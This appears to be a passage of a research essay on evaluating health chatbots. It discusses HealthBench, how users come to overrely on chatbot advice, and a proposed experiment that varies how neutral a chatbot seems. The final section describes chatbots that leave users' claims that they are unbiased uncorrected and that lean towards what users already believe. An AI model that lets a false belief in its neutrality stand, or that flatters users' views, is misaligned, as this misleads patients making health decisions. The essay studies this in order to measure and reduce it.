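Developers mostly evaluate health chatbots without any users. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, is probably the best-known example. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it focuses mostly on conversations with patients. The model being tested writes the next reply in a conversation, and another model checks it against the physicians' criteria.

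HealthBench covers much that matters for safety, including whether a model recognises an emergency and asks for missing information. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models' worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average, and that these two abilities were among the unreliable ones. Those models are now old, but the finding is a good reason to look beyond average scores.

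A high score still doesn't show that a user would do the right thing. Two replies could meet the same criterion by telling the man with the tight chest to get an ECG tonight, but he could easily miss that advice if it came after five paragraphs about stomach acid instead of in the opening sentence.

Tests without users also tend to supply the facts that real people leave out. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) warns that automated tests may overestimate how much models help, because the tests assume people know what context to share. Having another model play the patient doesn't solve this, since simulated patients did not predict how Bean and colleagues' human participants would do.

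Even the grading of the text has problems. The newer test described in OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) uses clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, so we can learn little from it about patients' questions. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) describes an automated check that flagged 65.4% of its criteria as misaligned or too rigid. A language model did the flagging and may have made some mistakes, but a physician's criterion can be medically correct and still measure the wrong thing.

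Tests that use people's own health records have similar gaps. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) examined eight tests involving data such as glucose readings and sleep records. Most tasks required models to analyse the data, and few covered earlier steps such as deciding what to record. A model that analyses a month of readings correctly could still mislead someone who took them at the wrong times.

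*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) comes closer to measuring reliance. Some of its criteria concern emotional dependence, such as whether a model claims to have feelings or undermines the user's other relationships. Others concern whether the model does the user's thinking for them, and give it credit for asking guiding questions. Both problems are plausible causes of overreliance, but the benchmark grades only what models write and doesn't measure what people then do. The best behaviour also depends on the situation, since guiding questions may help a student with an essay but a man who may be having a heart attack needs a direct answer.

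Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose measuring people instead. They point out that the usual measures assume a single piece of advice that is either right or wrong, whereas a conversation can influence someone gradually and an answer can be partly right. Their proposals include tracking how a user's view changes from one message to the next, planting errors to see whether people notice them, and recording whether people check what they are told. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of behaviour that go with overreliance, which might eventually let a system detect it during a chat.

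Many serious errors in medicine are omissions, so studies of reliance should account for answers that are only partly right. If a reply correctly explains indigestion but leaves out the signs of a heart attack, whether the user accepted it is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. A better measure would be whether the user did what the complete advice would have told them to do.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, such as whether the user reached their goal. This makes sense for writing or career advice, where there may be no right answer. In a single medical decision, though, a good outcome can be luck, since most people with chest pain will feel better by the next morning even if they follow reckless advice. Outcomes across thousands of users would reveal harm that cannot be detected by testing the text of the advice.

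### An experiment to test the neutrality theory

No study has varied how neutral a health chatbot seems to people and then recorded whether they follow its wrong advice. A good experiment would do both while letting people talk to the chatbot and check its answers as they would at home.

Participants would work through six imaginary cases, such as a neighbour with chest pain or a child with a fever, and decide what the patient should do. They could ask the chatbot whatever they liked, but the researchers would write each version of its final recommendation in advance, so that everyone who got that version read the same words. Each participant would get wrong advice in one case. That case would vary between participants, so some would get right advice on chest pain and others wrong advice. Some of the wrong advice would be too relaxed and some too alarming.

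Giving every participant identical advice is harder in real conversations, because the chatbot might contradict the script while answering a question. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) shows one way to handle this. Two coders read transcripts of 228 Chinese undergraduates discussing reasoning problems with ChatGPT and identified its last explicit recommendation. Students accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, or 39.7% if they first answered three questions about their own reasoning.

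Some of Ren's figures are inconsistent, however. Students who didn't answer the extra questions reportedly matched ChatGPT's recommendation 59% of the time. Given how often ChatGPT was right, they could have answered at most about 51% of the problems correctly, but Ren reports 72.4%. It is therefore hard to tell whether the questions made students more discerning or only more distrustful. A new study should report H and F for every group, along with the number of decisions used to calculate them.

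To change perceived neutrality, the researchers would tell half of the participants that a charity with nothing to sell runs the chatbot. The other half would read that a maker of home remedies runs it and profits when people treat themselves. Everyone would get the same information about the chatbot's accuracy. The German warning about a chatbot's data hardly changed how objective people found the chatbot, so the researchers would need to test their wording on a separate group first. They should also ask that group how competent the chatbot seems, because people may assume that a company with something to sell has built a worse one.

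This conflict of interest helps the experiment check why participants distrust the advice. The company gains when people stay at home, so participants who are thinking about its motives should become more suspicious of advice to stay at home, but not of advice to go to hospital. If they doubt both equally, they have probably just concluded that the chatbot isn't very good.

If perceived neutrality contributes to overreliance, people who think a charity runs the chatbot should more often follow its wrong advice to stay at home. They might be generally more willing to accept what it says, in which case c would be lower and d′ about the same. Or they might look less hard for mistakes, as the theory implies, in which case they would check less and d′ would be lower too. If the groups behave alike even though one thinks the chatbot is much less neutral, the theory is probably wrong about decisions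 like these.

Another group could get the same replies believing a nurse was typing them, with no information about who pays. Comparing this group with a similar one that knew it was talking to a chatbot would show whether people assume a machine is more neutral, and whether that assumption affects what they do.

Participants should be free to search the web, ask another chatbot or call a nurse provided by the study. The nurse shouldn't hear the chatbot's answer before giving her own, or she might defer to it. Researchers should record every check but score only the final decision, because someone who believes a wrong answer at first but then finds the mistake hasn't overrelied on it. They should ask only a random half of the participants for a first opinion. That would be enough to calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios and to test whether committing to an answer changes how people respond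 to advice.

The study would also need a much larger number of vulnerable users than usual. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but lay people aren't necessarily vulnerable. If 60% of people followed wrong advice from the charity's chatbot and 50% followed it from the company's, a study that gave each person one wrong answer would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the effect is ten points larger among people without a regular doctor would take about 760 people in each of four groups, or roughly 3,000 in all.

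Half of those 3,000 would have to be people without a doctor. In the KFF poll, 18% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. At that rate, researchers who recruited users at random would have to approach more than 8,000 to find 1,500, so recruiting through free clinics and community groups would be more practical.

Researchers should use imaginary cases, even though they make the results less realistic, because giving people false advice about their own symptoms would be wrong. They could make the decisions matter to participants by paying for good ones and deducting much more for a missed emergency than for a needless trip to the emergency room. They should correct each piece of wrong advice before participants leave, since someone may remember it when they have chest pain themselves.

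### Testing what a chatbot says when a user calls it unbiased

A chatbot can also strengthen or weaken a user's belief that it is neutral. A user might write, "I'm asking you because you're unbiased, unlike my doctor," and then describe her symptoms. If the chatbot thanks her and carries on, she may take that as confirmation. No published test seems to measure how often chatbots leave such claims uncorrected, but one could be based on existing tests. FalseQA, described in *H-Neurons* (2025), measures how often a model answers a question without correcting its false premise. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) introduces a test, which includes medical cases, where the user's misconception appears earlier in the conversation.

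To test whether a model corrects false claims about its neutrality, researchers could ask it the same health question many times, each time with a different remark about the model. Some remarks would be false, such as "you have no biases" or "you aren't influenced by what I think", and others true, such as "you don't get tired at the end of a shift". A good reply would correct only the false ones. For example, the reply might be that the chatbot earns no fee from the user's decision, but can pick up biases from its training and tends to lean towards what users already believe.

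The formulas for d′ and c also apply here, with H as the share of false remarks that the model corrects and F as the share of true remarks that it wrongly disputes. A model that adds "I may be biased" to every reply would correct all the false remarks, but it would have no discrimination because it would also dispute all the true ones.

The test should also check the medical advice itself. If a woman with chest pain calls the chatbot unbiased, it should tell her to get urgent help before it discusses its own limitations. A model that passes may still fail to change what users do, since an honest remark about bias could make them trust it more. Researchers could test this by adding the correction to some of the conversations in the experiment and comparing how much right and wrong advice people accept with and without it.
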